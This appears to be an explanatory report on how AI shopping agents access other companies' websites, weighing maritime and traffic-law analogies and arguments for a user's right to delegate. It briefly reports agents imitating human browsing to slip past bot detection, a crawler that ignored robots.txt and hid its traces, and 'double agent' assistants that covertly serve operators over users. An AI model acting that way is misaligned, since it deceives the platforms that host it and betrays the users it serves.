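# Rights and duties of AI agents acting inside other parties' systems

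## How AI agents came to act inside other people's systems

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes a series of actions, such as browsing, buying or posting, towards a goal with limited step-by-step direction from a person. Most of these actions take place in systems that someone else owns. An agent that books a table works inside a restaurant's reservation system, and an agent that replies to a message works inside a social network. The owners built these systems for human visitors, and few of them agreed to serve software. There are open questions in law, ethics and engineering about whether owners must serve agents, on what terms, and what agents owe them in return.

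Until recently, questions about agents' rights and duties had little practical importance because agents failed at much of what people asked them to do on the web. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, date the change to late 2025 and argue that an agent's usefulness now depends mainly on whether other companies let it into their systems. Puzzles and pages that change as they load still cause problems for agents, but Rinehart (2026), in *The Coming Fight to Define the Agentic Web*, expects private investment to solve these problems and considers the law a harder obstacle to overcome.

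By autumn 2026 the problem could affect ordinary shoppers. Meta launched a personal agent called Muse in September. Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon.com from Muse and then blocked the assistant, citing security, privacy and transparency (Bishop, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, 2026). Shopify, whose software runs many smaller online shops, welcomed the same agent (Goswami, *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*, 2026). The split persisted into the holiday season, as Meta, OpenAI and others rolled out shopping agents that some retailers accepted and others kept out (Marketplace, *Some retailers try blocking agentic AI shoppers*, 2026).

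### Four parties to one purchase

Suppose a user needs a new washing machine. She wants a quiet front-loader no wider than 60 centimetres, for under 600 euros, delivered within the week. She has an account at a large online shop, which stores her address, payment card and past orders. She gives her agent the requirements and tells it to choose a machine and buy it.

The user is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts; legal writers say "principal". The operator is the company or person that builds or runs the agent. The platform is the website, network or programming interface in which the agent acts and which belongs to neither of them, here the shop. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026), a position paper by a company that filters traffic for a large part of the web, uses these three roles. Pattison and colleagues use user, agent and platform.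 Neither scheme includes the bystander, a person who is not the agent's user but whose data it handles or whose interests it affects on the platform. In the washing machine example, the bystanders include everyone who wrote a review that the agent reads.

An agent can save its user time and perhaps get her a better price. Pattison and colleagues expect much more, including the kind of help with negotiations and unfair charges that mainly the wealthy can buy today. The shop wants the sale too, but it is worse off in some ways when an agent visits in the customer's place. The customer doesn't see its advertising, its fraud checks are designed for human shoppers, and it bears the cost when she disputes an order her agent placed. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) sets out these complaints, which come from Cloudflare, a company that sells websites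 tools to control agents.

An operator wants its agent to work in as many shops as possible. It may also want to take over the shop's relationship with the customer. Bishop describes the Amazon and Meta quarrel as part of a larger fight over who controls that relationship. The operator's interests can also differ from the user's. *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency* (Komaitis and Chowdhury, 2026) compares AI agents with brokers and estate agents, who work from incomplete information and may drift from what the client wanted. Unlike a broker, an AI agent is usually built and managed by a company. If that company took a commission from one manufacturer, the user would struggle to notice that her agent favoured the brand.

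Bystanders have the least say. The reviewers never dealt with the agent or its operator, and another customer may lose the last machine in stock to software that checked the page every few seconds. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) point out that when an agent does real damage, the people harmed have no recourse unless someone can trace the agent to a responsible party.

### Four ways in

The simplest way for an agent to access the shop's website is to fetch a public page. A program on the operator's server requests the page for one washing machine and receives the text. The shop's server records an internet address in a data centre and a user-agent string, which the requesting program supplies to identify itself. It receives no information about the user. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* describes the first generation of AI fetchers as identifying themselves this way, under names such as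 ChatGPT-User and PerplexityBot. The agent can get specifications, prices and reviews by fetching pages, but it cannot place the order that way.

A programming interface lets software use a platform through a fixed set of commands, such as "search products" or "create order", and returns structured data instead of web pages. The operator's server usually sends the commands, though a small program on the user's own computer can also do so. Each command normally carries a key that the platform has issued to a developer or an account holder, so the platform knows whose key it is and can cancel it. The platform also decides which commands exist, so a shop can let agents search its products through the interface but not order them. Cloudflare's *Building an open Agentic Internet* calls sites with such interfaces "callable" and contrasts them with pages built for people to click through. These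 interfaces are becoming more common. Fortune (2026) lists Visa, Stripe and DoorDash among companies with command-line tools aimed at agents. It reports that about a quarter of developers now design interfaces mainly for agents, and that more than half cite unauthorized agent access as a security concern.

Where a shop offers no such interface, an agent can use the site by operating a browser, as a person would. Many consumer products run that browser in the operator's cloud, so the shop receives clicks and keystrokes from the operator's machine. If the user has lent the agent her login, the shop sees her account but not her device or usual location, which its fraud checks rely on. Rijo reports that Cloudflare groups these agents with older intermediaries such as virtual private networks, which also route many people's traffic through one company's machines. A shop that blocks the operator's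 IP address because of one fraudster also blocks every honest customer who uses the same agent.

The agent can also act in the user's own browser, where she is already logged in. Pattison and colleagues describe several versions: agents such as OpenClaw that take direct control of a logged-in browser, browser plugins, and agents that use the user's cookies, the small files that let a site recognise a returning customer. When the agent controls her browser directly, its requests come from her home internet address, her device and her session, so the shop cannot tell the agent from the user by the connection. It can only look at behaviour, such as the rhythm of clicks and the path of the cursor, which capable agents can also imitate.

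People mix these routes. A user might pick three washing machines herself and leave the comparison and checkout to an agent. Lee and Elmore report in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* that sessions on Cloudflare's network often pass from human to agent and back, so a shop that classifies a visitor only on arrival will misjudge part of such a visit.

### An agent is not a crawler

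A crawler is a program that collects pages in bulk for a search index, an archive or AI training, rather than for one user's request. The washing-machine agent may read thirty product pages and stops once it has bought a machine, while a training crawler tries to read the whole catalogue and comes back for changes. A single page request from either can look much the same. They differ in who asked for the page and why. According to Cloudflare's *The age of agents*, only the owners of bots used to direct them, but now individual end users do too. The effect was visible in Cloudflare's traffic data from July 2025, where user-requested fetches rose and fell with the time of day, as human activity does, while training crawls followed no clear cycle.

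Pattison and colleagues think the distinction matters morally. Earlier bots mostly did things that no human visitor could do alone, and many served purposes that sites had good reason to resist, such as harvesting data or copying a competitor's prices. An agent can limit itself to what its user is able and entitled to do. They concede that it may also go further. For example, an agent looking for a restaurant may scrape reviews from many sites or send out its own bot.

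Rinehart's objection is about volume. Biology limits how much a human personal shopper can do, whereas an operator can run many copies of an agent in parallel, and commercial systems depend on the slower human pace. This seems right, even when every copy acts for a real user. An agent told to check the price of every washing machine in the shop once a minute for a month is acting on one user's request, but it loads the server like a crawler.

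### The older settlement and why it failed

According to Pattison and colleagues, websites before 2024 controlled automated visitors partly through robots.txt, a text file in which a site states which automated visitors may fetch which pages. Compliance is voluntary, and most crawlers complied. Sites also looked for obvious bots by checking for suspicious user-agent strings, internet addresses with a bad reputation, traces of a browser running without a screen, or requests faster than any person could make. Many sites also banned automated access outright in their terms of service. Lee and Elmore recall that the rule of thumb in web security was to treat bots as bad and humans as good. This rule was crude but worked tolerably while people did their own shopping.

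AI companies first strained the arrangement by ignoring it. Pattison and colleagues name PerplexityBot, which is on TollBit's list of self-declared fetchers, as an early program that disregarded robots.txt and hid its traces. Browsing agents then did more damage, because the checks look for signs of automation and an agent in a real browser shows few of them. The checks also stopped measuring what site operators cared about. HUMAN Security's *The CISO’s Guide to AI and Agentic Traffic* describes an agent that browses products rapidly and completes a checkout, and that behaves the same way whether it is a consumer's assistant or a fraud operation. A shop therefore turns away paying customers if it blocks all automation, and lets in the better-disguised fraud if it admits whatever looks human. Sites also exclude some agents by mistake. *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing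 the web* (Parvez, 2026) lists agents that sites mistake for scrapers alongside those they refuse on security grounds or by choice.

Platforms have responded with rules, threats and lawsuits. eBay's user agreement now bans "buy-for-me agents", while Shopify requires a human review step before such an agent completes a purchase, as Rinehart recounts. Nikita Bier, an executive at the social network X, threatened to ban users who experimented with OpenClaw-style access. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity. Companies have also tried to agree on a common means of access. Google worked with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart to develop its Universal Commerce Protocol, a shared standard for agents and merchants.

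Cloudflare argues that sites will soon be unable to refuse all agents. A site could once block an intermediary and ask visitors to turn it off, but the company says this will not work once most traffic comes through agents. Rijo notes that Cloudflare gives neither a current figure for agent traffic nor a date by which it expects agents to carry most traffic.

### How much of the traffic comes from agents

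The best recent breakdown of AI bot requests by purpose comes from Cloudflare Radar, Cloudflare's public statistics service. TechnologyChecker retrieved the data on 1 October 2026 for its *AI Crawler Statistics Q3 2026* (2026). The table gives each purpose's percentage of requests from AI bots that Cloudflare has verified. "User action" means a fetch triggered by a person's request.

| Purpose declared by the operator | Q3 2025 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
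|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 40.82 | 49.93 | 47.62 |
| Mixed | 55.59 | 42.96 | 38.86 |
| Search | 1.32 | 4.05 | 8.26 |
| User action | 1.82 | 2.45 | 3.66 |
| Undeclared | 0.45 | 0.60 | 1.60 |

Training crawlers made about thirteen requests for every one triggered by a user. On shopping sites the user-action share was lower, at 2.38%. The September data were provisional, and Cloudflare has relabelled the series twice since July, moving requests between training and other categories. The search share for August 2026 halved between two retrievals, but neither revision changed the user-action figures. The measured share also depends on how bots are classified. When Cloudflare sorts verified bots by type instead of declared purpose, "AI assistants" account for 3.35% of all verified-bot requests in the same quarter, about a tenth of the AI total.

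HUMAN Security, which sells protection against bots, measured traffic from software closer to true agents, which navigates pages, fills in forms and completes transactions. Across a subset of its customers in 2025, such agents made up about 1.7% of AI traffic, compared with 67.5% for training crawlers and 31.9% for scrapers that fetch fresh data for AI search and similar products (the shares add up to slightly more than 100%). Agent traffic had grown by 7,851% in a year, from almost nothing. HUMAN Security found that most of these agents looked at product listings, while a growing number reached user accounts and checkout pages.

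Some much larger published figures measure something else. Wheatley (2026), in *AI agent web traffic has surpassed that of humans*, attributed more web traffic to agents than to people. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) claims more narrowly that over half the traffic reaching sites on the company's network is automated, and that AI agents are the fastest-growing part of that automated traffic. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026), which also draws on Cloudflare Radar, puts bots at only 35.49% of web requests in the third quarter. Neither Cloudflare's figure nor TechnologyChecker's shows that agents generate more traffic than people, and the declared user-requested part is still small. Cloudflare presents a majority of agentic traffic only as a forecast.

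All these counts probably understate agent traffic. Fortune explains that detection systems register only traffic that identifies itself or matches a known signature. They detect a named fetcher reading a product page from a data centre, but they would usually count an agent ordering a washing machine from the user's own browser as a human customer.

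## Innocent passage and traffic rules as models for agents

The law of the sea lets foreign ships cross the waters off another country's coast if they behave in certain ways, and road traffic law lets strangers drive on the same streets under common rules. Both combine a right to be somewhere with duties towards whoever is already there, so they might offer suitable rules for an agent in somebody else's system.

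### Innocent passage through coastal waters

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives a coastal state sovereignty over its territorial sea, a belt of water up to 12 nautical miles wide. A state can usually turn foreigners away on land, but it must let foreign ships cross its territorial sea so long as they do not harm its peace, good order or security. Ships of every state have this right, called innocent passage, and need no permission to use it. Part II of the convention, *Territorial Sea and Contiguous Zone*, gives the details.

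Under Article 18, a ship is in passage only if it is crossing the territorial sea or travelling to or from a port, and is moving continuously and expeditiously. It may stop or anchor only where ordinary navigation, an emergency or someone else's distress requires it.

Article 19 lists twelve kinds of activity that end a ship's innocence. Several are military, such as weapons practice and launching aircraft. Those with closer parallels in software are fishing, interfering with communications, collecting information, research or survey work, and any other activity without a direct bearing on passage. Collecting information counts only if it threatens the state's defence or security, while survey work ends innocence even if it does no harm.

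Under Article 20, submarines must travel on the surface and show their flag. Ships must also obey the coastal state's rules on subjects such as safety, pollution, fisheries and customs, and the state must publish those rules. The state may not regulate the design, construction, crew or equipment of foreign ships except to apply generally accepted international standards.

The coastal state has further duties in return. Article 24 forbids it to impose requirements that would in practice deny passage, or to discriminate "in form or in fact" against any state's ships or cargoes. Article 25 lets it stop passage that is not innocent. It may also close specified areas temporarily if its security requires this, but it must treat all foreign ships alike and publish the closure before it takes effect. Under Article 26 it cannot charge ships merely for passing through, but it can charge for specific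 services at the same rates for everyone.

Different rules apply in ports. A ship exercises innocent passage on its way to port, but the right generally ends at the baseline, which in most places is the low-water line along the coast. The waters behind the baseline are internal waters, where the state has the same sovereignty as on land, as the law professor Krishnamurthy explains in *Anchoring Digital Sovereignty* (2025). Article 25 therefore also lets the state enforce any conditions it has set for entering its ports.

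### The stronger right in straits

Ships often have no practical alternative to a strait such as Gibraltar. *Straits Used for International Navigation*, Part III of the United Nations convention, gives ships and aircraft a right of transit passage through straits that connect two stretches of open sea. The states along the strait may not suspend this right, even for their own security. They may designate sea lanes and publish non-discriminatory rules on safety, pollution, fishing and the loading of goods or people. Ships must proceed without delay and need prior permission for any research or survey work.

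Transit passage, the stronger right, depends on need, since it does not apply in some straits where ships have an equally convenient route through open water. It also requires less disclosure than innocent passage, because Part III of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea does not repeat the rule that submarines must surface.

### Earlier comparisons with the internet

In *Innocent Packets?*, the United States Navy lawyer Barney (2001) applied both rights to computer networks. Barney considers a case in which State A lawfully answers an attack by State Z with a cyberattack, and the data cross the networks of six neutral states. To decide whether this violates the neutral states' sovereignty, Barney divides each country's part of cyberspace in two. Internal cyberspace consists of systems that normally only authorized users can reach, while territorial cyberspace consists of sites open to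 almost everyone. A password, a registration requirement or a fee is good evidence of the boundary, but a warning banner alone probably is not.

Barney prefers transit passage for military purposes because neutral states cannot suspend it and forces can travel in their normal mode, which for submarines means submerged. Barney admits a bias towards making information weapons usable and warns against "slavish application" of the analogy.

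The boundary at the password is easy to apply to agents. In the washing machine example, the shop's product pages would be territorial waters and the customer's account would be internal waters. Barney also reports the American view that a ship's cargo, destination or purpose cannot make its passage harmful, and that a warship's capacity to fight is not in itself an activity. By the same reasoning, a shop could not turn away an agent merely because it was able to copy the whole catalogue.

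Krishnamurthy uses the law of the sea for the opposite purpose, to restrain states. The African Union holds that unauthorized access to computer infrastructure in a state's territory violates its sovereignty even when it does no harm. Krishnamurthy objects that a Canadian could then read an Indian newspaper online only with the Indian government's permission, and proposes a sliding scale instead. A state would have full control over systems such as defence networks and the power grid. It would have to admit foreigners to other systems on its territory on terms like those of innocent passage, and would have still weaker powers over data that only pass through the country. Krishnamurthy presents this as a direction for future law and applies it to governments, not to the private owners of websites.

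Other writers have used the comparison more loosely or rejected it. *What the Law of the Sea Teaches Us* (2007) likens the early internet to the free seas, which states left largely unregulated until they learned how to control them. Pierozzi (2017) calls the "cyber sea" metaphor questionable. Conflicting state interests made maritime law slow and unwieldy to codify, whereas cyberspace emerged within a few decades and its problems involve many parties besides states.

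Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz (2025), in *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions*, have since extended the comparison to AI agents through the automatic identification system (AIS), the radio signals by which ships report their identity and position. They argue that agents, most of which are practically invisible today, need registries, unique identifiers and central incident reporting. But AIS signals can be faked. Bouyayachen (2026), in *Is the Captain a Code*, cites NATO reports of a surge in faked signals in 2025 from the "shadow fleet", ships that evade sanctions. The user-agent strings that agents send to websites are just as easy to fake. Honest operators would identify themselves under either system, but platforms are mainly worried about dishonest ones.

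### Rules of the road

Traffic law also protects people who are merely nearby, whereas innocent passage gives a formal position only to ships and states. In most countries a car must carry a number plate that links it, through an official register, to a responsible person. The driver must pass a test to get a licence, and someone must insure the car against injury to others. Road signs look much the same from town to town. Drivers owe care to everyone on or beside the road, including pedestrians who have no licence, plate or insurance.

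*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses road safety to distinguish two ways of controlling agents. Driver training changes the driver, much as fine-tuning changes an AI model. Traffic lights, roundabouts, emergency lanes and speed cameras work from outside the car, and the paper compares them to shared systems outside the agent, such as certificates and separate interfaces. The distinction is useful to platforms because a shop cannot inspect how an operator trained its agent but can control what the agent encounters when it arrives. The paper also compares number plates to identifiers that link an agent to a person or company without publishing the name.

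Chan and colleagues proposed an "agent channel" that, like a traffic lane, would separate agents' traffic from everyone else's. A platform could then shut the channel during an incident without affecting human visitors. Platforms could attract agents to it with simpler pages and higher request limits. They warned that this was urgent, because there would be less reason to switch once agents could handle ordinary web pages, as many now can.

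Research on automated vehicles suggests how such rules could treat newcomers. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) describes software that expresses UK Highway Code rules in a form that both people and automated vehicles can use. In its simulations, monitoring programs detect and record violations by either kind of driver. The aim is for automated vehicles to obey traffic law without adding to the burden on other road users. Online, the same principle would mean that human shoppers should not have to solve more verification puzzles because agents use the same sites.

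Licensing transfers less well to agents because an operator can replace the model inside an agent overnight, whereas a driving test remains informative for years. Certifiers can also fail. Chan and colleagues describe how TrustArc, formerly TRUSTe, certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them. A 2009 study by Edelman found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one.

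### Candidate rules for agents

The table adapts these rules into candidate rules for agents. The last column lists the works that draw each comparison, or "Made here" if the comparison is this report's own.

| Existing rule | Candidate rule for agents | Who draws the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Passage is continuous and expeditious (art. 18) | An agent finishes its task and leaves, without needless repeat visits | Made here |
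| Listed acts end innocence (art. 19) | Harmful acts, such as disrupting the service, end an agent's access; mere capability does not | Barney, for military data; made here for agents |
| No survey work, and nothing without direct bearing on passage (art. 19) | An agent collects and does only what its task needs | Made here |
| Submarines surface and show their flag (art. 20) | An agent discloses that it is an agent and who operates it | Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz, from ship tracking; made here from art. 20 |
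| The state publishes its rules and leaves ship design to common standards (art. 21) | A platform publishes its rules for agents and prescribes their design only where a common standard exists | Made here |
| Sea lanes (art. 22) and road lanes | A platform offers agents a separate interface | Chan and colleagues, from roads; made here from sea lanes |
| No discrimination in form or in fact (art. 24) | A platform applies the same rules to every operator, including itself | Made here |
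| Closures are temporary, local and published (art. 25) | A platform limits and announces any general closure to agents | Made here |
| Charges only for services (art. 26) | A platform charges agents only for what they use, at equal rates | Made here |
| No suspension of transit through straits (art. 44) | Companies that carry traffic between agents and platforms do not block agents on their own initiative | Barney, for military data; made here for agents |
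| Number plates | An identifier leads to a responsible person or company | Chan and colleagues |
| Driving licences | An agent passes a test before it takes high-stakes actions | Made here |
| Common road signs | Platforms state their rules in one machine-readable format | Made here |
| Speed limits | A platform limits requests and adds up all the agents of one operator | Made here |
| Compulsory insurance | An operator insures against damage to platforms and bystanders | Made here |
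| Care towards everyone on the road | An agent avoids harm to bystanders as well as to its user and the platform | *Mind the Gaps*, for automated vehicles; made here for agents |

### Platforms are owners, and agents come to trade

The maritime rules limit states, whereas a platform is private property, which weakens the historical case for a right of entry. Krishnamurthy recounts the argument of Hugo Grotius, the seventeenth-century Dutch jurist, that nobody can own the sea because nobody can occupy it. A shop built its website and pays for the servers, so this argument gives agents no claim on it. States also benefit from innocent passage when their own ships sail abroad. Meta would benefit similarly from a right of entry for agents because it has its Muse agent as well as its social networks, but a small shop with no agent would only have to admit other parties' agents.

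Private property can still be subject to rights of passage. Krishnamurthy cites the jurist Philip Jessup, who in 1927 described innocent passage as a servitude, the property-law term for a burden on one owner's land that benefits someone else, such as a neighbour's right to cross a field. Such rights usually come from an agreement, long use or a statute, and they often meet a particular need. A user has a weak claim to use her agent in one shop if a dozen others sell the same washing machine. Her claim is stronger against a tax office's website or a social network that all her friends use, for the same reason that ships have a stronger right of passage through a strait with no convenient alternative.

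Another difficulty is that most agents visit a platform to do something there rather than to pass through it. The washing machine agent visits the shop to buy something, so it resembles a ship heading for port, where the host sets the conditions. Read literally, Article 19 would forbid both comparing thirty machines, which resembles survey work, and buying one, which has no direct bearing on passage.

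The test works better with the user's task in place of passage. An agent would then act innocently as long as everything it did had a direct bearing on that task. This version is harder to enforce, however, because a shop cannot see the instructions a customer gave her agent, whereas a coastal state can watch a ship's course.

An agent's traffic does literally pass through the networks between it and a platform. Barney treats a country's telecommunications infrastructure as the equivalent of a strait, and Krishnamurthy would give states limited powers over the part of the internet's design that carries data between devices. For agents, a traffic filter such as Cloudflare's is a closer equivalent. A shop that asks Cloudflare to refuse agents is like a state closing its own port, but if Cloudflare refused them without being asked, that would be like closing a strait, and the agents' users would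 have a much stronger complaint.

### Cheap copies and missing flag states

Maritime and traffic law both regulate vehicles individually. Because ships are expensive and a person can drive only one car at a time, these rules also limit total traffic. An operator, however, can copy an agent at almost no cost. If ten thousand agents each check one price once a minute, the shop receives about 167 requests a second, although each agent looks harmless by itself. Article 19 covers the conduct of a single ship, so a similar rule for agents would not help the shop.

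Limits on agents therefore have to apply to the person or company behind them. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that any agent taking economically significant actions should belong to a registered legal entity, which it calls an A-corp, and should present credentials when it transacts. Businesses would have to check those credentials, as banks check customers' identities. People who shop for themselves would face no new checks. A platform could then add up the activity of all copies under one registration, though an operator could still evade the limit if new registrations were cheap.

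Ships also have a flag state, the country where they are registered, which must regulate their safety and exercise jurisdiction on board. Agents have nothing comparable. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) notes that the infrastructure for identifying and registering agents is missing. The European Union's register covers only certain high-risk AI systems and, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), probably misses most agents. The register also records that a system exists but does not link its later behaviour to that record. The nearest thing to a flag state's duty, described by the online law forum Just Security, is that international law arguably requires states to take care when they allow companies to develop or deploy agents on their territory. That duty is too general to give a shop much practical help.

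The lack of a flag state matters less for compensation than it might seem. Article 31 makes flag states responsible for damage by warships and other non-commercial government ships, but not for damage by merchant ships. When a shipowner is out of reach, maritime law lets a court arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay the claim. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) suggests adapting this remedy to AI agents. It works for ships because they are valuable and cannot be copied. An operator would lose almost nothing if one copy of an agent were shut down, so a court or platform would need to collect from something scarce, such as a deposit or an insurance policy.

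### The parts worth keeping

Traffic law is a better guide than innocent passage to how agents should behave. It is written for people who use the road for their own purposes, share it with strangers and sometimes cause damage. Identifiers, insurance, common signs and speed limits all carry over to agents, provided that they also apply to operators and users. Licensing every agent seems excessive, because a mistaken restaurant booking does far less harm than a car crash and compulsory testing would favour large operators. Tests make more sense for agents that move large sums or handle medical records.

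The law of the sea has more to offer on how platforms should behave. A platform can publish its rules, treat operators equally in practice as well as on paper, respond to what agents do instead of what they could do, and keep general closures short and limited. These practices apply whether an agent is passing through or trading. Equal treatment would still let a shop exclude an operator whose agents had committed fraud, because the shop would be responding to conduct. The ban on charging for mere passage mostly does not apply online, because every page a shop sends is a service that costs money to provide, but the requirement to charge equal rates still can.

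The right of entry applies least well to agents. It is a plausible default for public pages, because the owner already shows them to everyone and an agent reading at a modest pace takes little. An unimpeded right, like the one ships have in straits, fits companies that carry traffic between agents and platforms, and perhaps platforms that have no substitute. Behind a login, even the maritime model lets the host decide whom to admit. Traffic law does not provide a right of entry either, because its rules presuppose that the public may use the road. A user who wants to send her agent into her own account against the platform's wishes needs an argument based on her own right to be there.

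## Whether a user may send an agent wherever the user may go

A customer of the online shop may browse its pages, log in to her account and order a washing machine. The main argument for letting her agent do the same rests on her rights and gives the agent none of its own:

1. The user is entitled to use the service.
2. A person may ordinarily exercise an entitlement through a delegate.
3. The agent claims nothing of its own and only exercises the user's entitlement.
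4. The platform therefore needs a reason to refuse the agent.

On this argument, a platform may not exclude a user's agent merely because it is software. The argument does not settle how good a reason the platform needs, and its supporters disagree about that.

### Versions of the argument

Pattison and colleagues hold that a user who may use a service should be free to delegate that access to an authenticated agent, with a strong presumption against blocking it. They compare the agent to a surrogate who makes medical decisions for a patient. The surrogate exercises the patient's authority, so blocking the surrogate blocks the patient. They also compare the agent to a browser the user has chosen, and a site should not make access depend on that choice. They cite the law of agency as well, which governs people who act for others. Under it, a delegate owes loyalty and obedience, and does wrong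 by exceeding instructions. An agent that gathered training data for its maker while running a user's errand would exceed its instructions and lose the principle's protection.

*Towards an Agent-First Web* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from the openness of the early web, which Tim Berners-Lee designed so that any program could fetch any page without negotiating first. Its "agent-as-human-proxy principle" gives an agent the same presumption of access as the person it represents, "no more, no less". Anyone may read a free page anonymously, so an agent may too. A subscriber's agent may use her subscription. A person may not copy a million pages for resale, and neither may that person's agent. The principle does not cover collecting text to train commercial AI models or gathering content to serve many users at once, because no individual does anything like either.

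The two versions lead to the same result for most ordinary errands but differ in what the agent inherits from the user. Under the human-proxy principle, the agent takes on the user's obligations along with her access, so it owes a publisher exactly what she would owe. Pattison and colleagues' principle covers only access. They separately require agents to identify themselves and platforms to keep any restrictions on agents proportionate to concrete risks.

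They also differ on when a platform may refuse an agent. Bandara and colleagues would have platforms limit how much agents take and block only malicious behaviour. Pattison and colleagues accept more reasons, including that some places, such as support groups, exist for people to talk to people. Their approach would let a forum for bereaved parents turn away an agent that makes few requests and behaves well, which Bandara and colleagues' approach apparently would not. Pattison and colleagues seem right here, since the parents want to talk to other parents whether or not the agent is malicious.

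Pattison and colleagues also differ from Bandara and colleagues over training data. If a user agreed to let the operator train its models on everything her agent read, the agent would no longer be exceeding her instructions. To rule out the training, Pattison and colleagues would have to rely on their further condition that the agent respect every limit that binds the user. Bandara and colleagues would rule it out whatever she had agreed to.

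Other writers define the right more narrowly. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) describes a user's authority to let an automated proxy use the privileges her account already has. This authority is revocable, leaves her as the account holder, and covers only how she uses those privileges. It includes no right to scrape, bypass CAPTCHAs, or demand a new API. The economists Andrey Fradkin and Alex Imas, whose proposal Rinehart reports, would give users a right to deploy an agent if it works through the user's own browser and credentials, acts only at her direction, identifies itself as an AI agent acting for her, and collects no more data than the transaction needs. The *AI AGENT Act Discussion Draft* (Office of Senator Warner, 2026) would write a right of delegation into US law for large platforms, though the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that it does not address agents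 that act through the user's own browser.

### Terms that exclude automation

A platform can answer that the user cannot delegate a permission she never had. Her access depends on the platform's terms, and eBay's terms, for example, ban agents that buy for people.

Zhang and Xu reply that terms of use usually cover whether a person may use a service but contain little about whether she must do so by hand. The objection has no basis where the terms don't address automation, but where they ban it, the argument's supporters have to explain why the ban should not be decisive. In the UK, a consumer term can be unfair if it creates a significant imbalance between the parties' rights, and Mondaq raises that test for clauses that bar automated tools. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* argues more broadly that if a site's terms could dictate what software its visitors use, the site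 could also ban ad blockers and sue any browser maker that built one in.

Rinehart objects that a right to use agents would require the government to override private contracts, and that companies would have to rebuild their systems before anyone has settled the standards. Agents that click the same buttons as a person would require less rebuilding, although a shop's fraud checks might still need work. The right would indeed override contracts, but consumer law already overrides some terms, so the purpose of a particular ban on agents matters.

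Suppose a publisher sells unlimited reading for ten euros a month. It can charge so little because subscribers get tired after a few articles. A ban on automated reading is part of that bargain, and a subscriber whose agent reads the whole archive every night is taking something she did not pay for. A shop that bans other companies' agents so that customers will use its own assistant has no comparable excuse. The objection therefore succeeds against some agents on some services, and the platform has to explain what its ban protects before anyone can tell whether the objection applies there.

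### Accounts that nobody may share

Many services forbid subscribers to lend their logins to friends, and it is not obvious why they should have to let subscribers lend them to software. Pattison and colleagues raise this difficulty themselves. They answer that a friend gets to use the service without paying, whereas an agent would never have bought its own subscription, so the service loses no customer.

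That answer explains the usual ban but also suggests that the ban is too broad, since a paid assistant who logs in to order an employer's washing machine gets nothing for free either. Platforms have another reason to dislike password sharing, and it applies to agents as much as to friends. A password opens everything in the account to whoever holds it, and the customer can revoke that access only by changing the password.

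Bandara and colleagues propose one technical remedy, in which a subscriber logs in to the publisher herself and generates a separate credential for her agent. The credential would name the agent, state her subscription level and the permitted uses, and last until a set date or until she revoked it. It would build on OAuth, a widely used standard for giving one service limited access to an account on another without sharing the password. An agent in the user's own browser may not need her password. Educated Guesswork explains that the browser can stay logged in without sending the login secrets to the company that runs the AI model.

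The premise says "ordinarily" because some entitlements are personal. A student may not send a delegate to an exam, and the members of a dating site reasonably expect to be writing to each other. The medical comparison is also limited, because a surrogate decides for a patient who cannot, while most people who send an agent shopping could do the shopping themselves. The comparison fits best when a user could not manage the site unaided. A blind customer facing a badly built checkout page, for example, has a stronger claim to use an agent.

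### What operators gain

The premise that the agent claims nothing of its own is the weakest of the three, because the company behind the software has interests even though the software has none. An operator can charge for the service, learn what its customers buy and perhaps earn commissions from sellers. In a letter to Perplexity, Amazon (2025) complained that Perplexity's terms gave it broad rights to collect passwords, payment methods and shopping histories from customers who used its Comet browser, and disclaimed responsibility for keeping that information safe. Amazon was Perplexity's opponent in a dispute, but its complaint concerns published terms that anyone can check.

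In *Rise of the Knowmebots*, Whitt (2025) warns of "double agents", assistants that claim to represent a user while covertly working for others. Whitt proposes pairing a right to delegate with duties of care and loyalty. Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* recommends that lawmakers either require agents to work for their users or ensure users know when an agent does not.

The comparison between agents and browsers also has weaknesses. *What's Missing in the 'Agentic' Story* (2026) argues that people can trust browsers because public standards bodies negotiate what a browser may do, and because users can switch to a competing one. Both users and sites therefore know roughly what to expect. Nobody has defined what an AI agent will or won't do, so a site that admits one cannot tell what will happen to its data. Educated Guesswork favours letting users choose their agents but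 concedes that nothing technical stops an operator from sending the user's browser commands unrelated to her request.

A reasonable reply is that a delegate can be paid and still act for someone else, as a personal assistant does. The important question is whether the operator uses the visit for something besides the user's task. Wu's *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* proposes a legal test based on this idea for the main US statute against unauthorized access to computers. An operator would presumptively inherit its user's authorization and would lose it once it used her login for its own commercial projects. It could still send a picture of the page to its server so that the model can choose the next click, because that is part of the user's task.

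Wu admits that the platform never sees the user's instructions, but proposes that it can examine the agent's requests when they reach its servers and learn the rest through a lawsuit. That may work for Amazon, but a small shop is unlikely to sue, and some disloyalty, such as steering the user towards a brand that pays a commission, leaves no trace in the requests.

But that kind of disloyalty mainly wrongs the user, who paid for advice and got a sales pitch. Of the two, only harvesting the catalogue for the operator's own use gives the shop its own complaint, because it takes something from the shop. The premise becomes defensible if it is restated as the claim that neither the agent nor its operator uses the visit for anything beyond the user's task, but it is then no longer automatically true of every agent.

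### A thousand tireless delegates

The argument that users may send an agent wherever they may go themselves might justify each visit but still allow too many in total, because operators can run many copies of an agent. Platforms have told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering a single user's question may generate twenty times the traffic of a human visitor.

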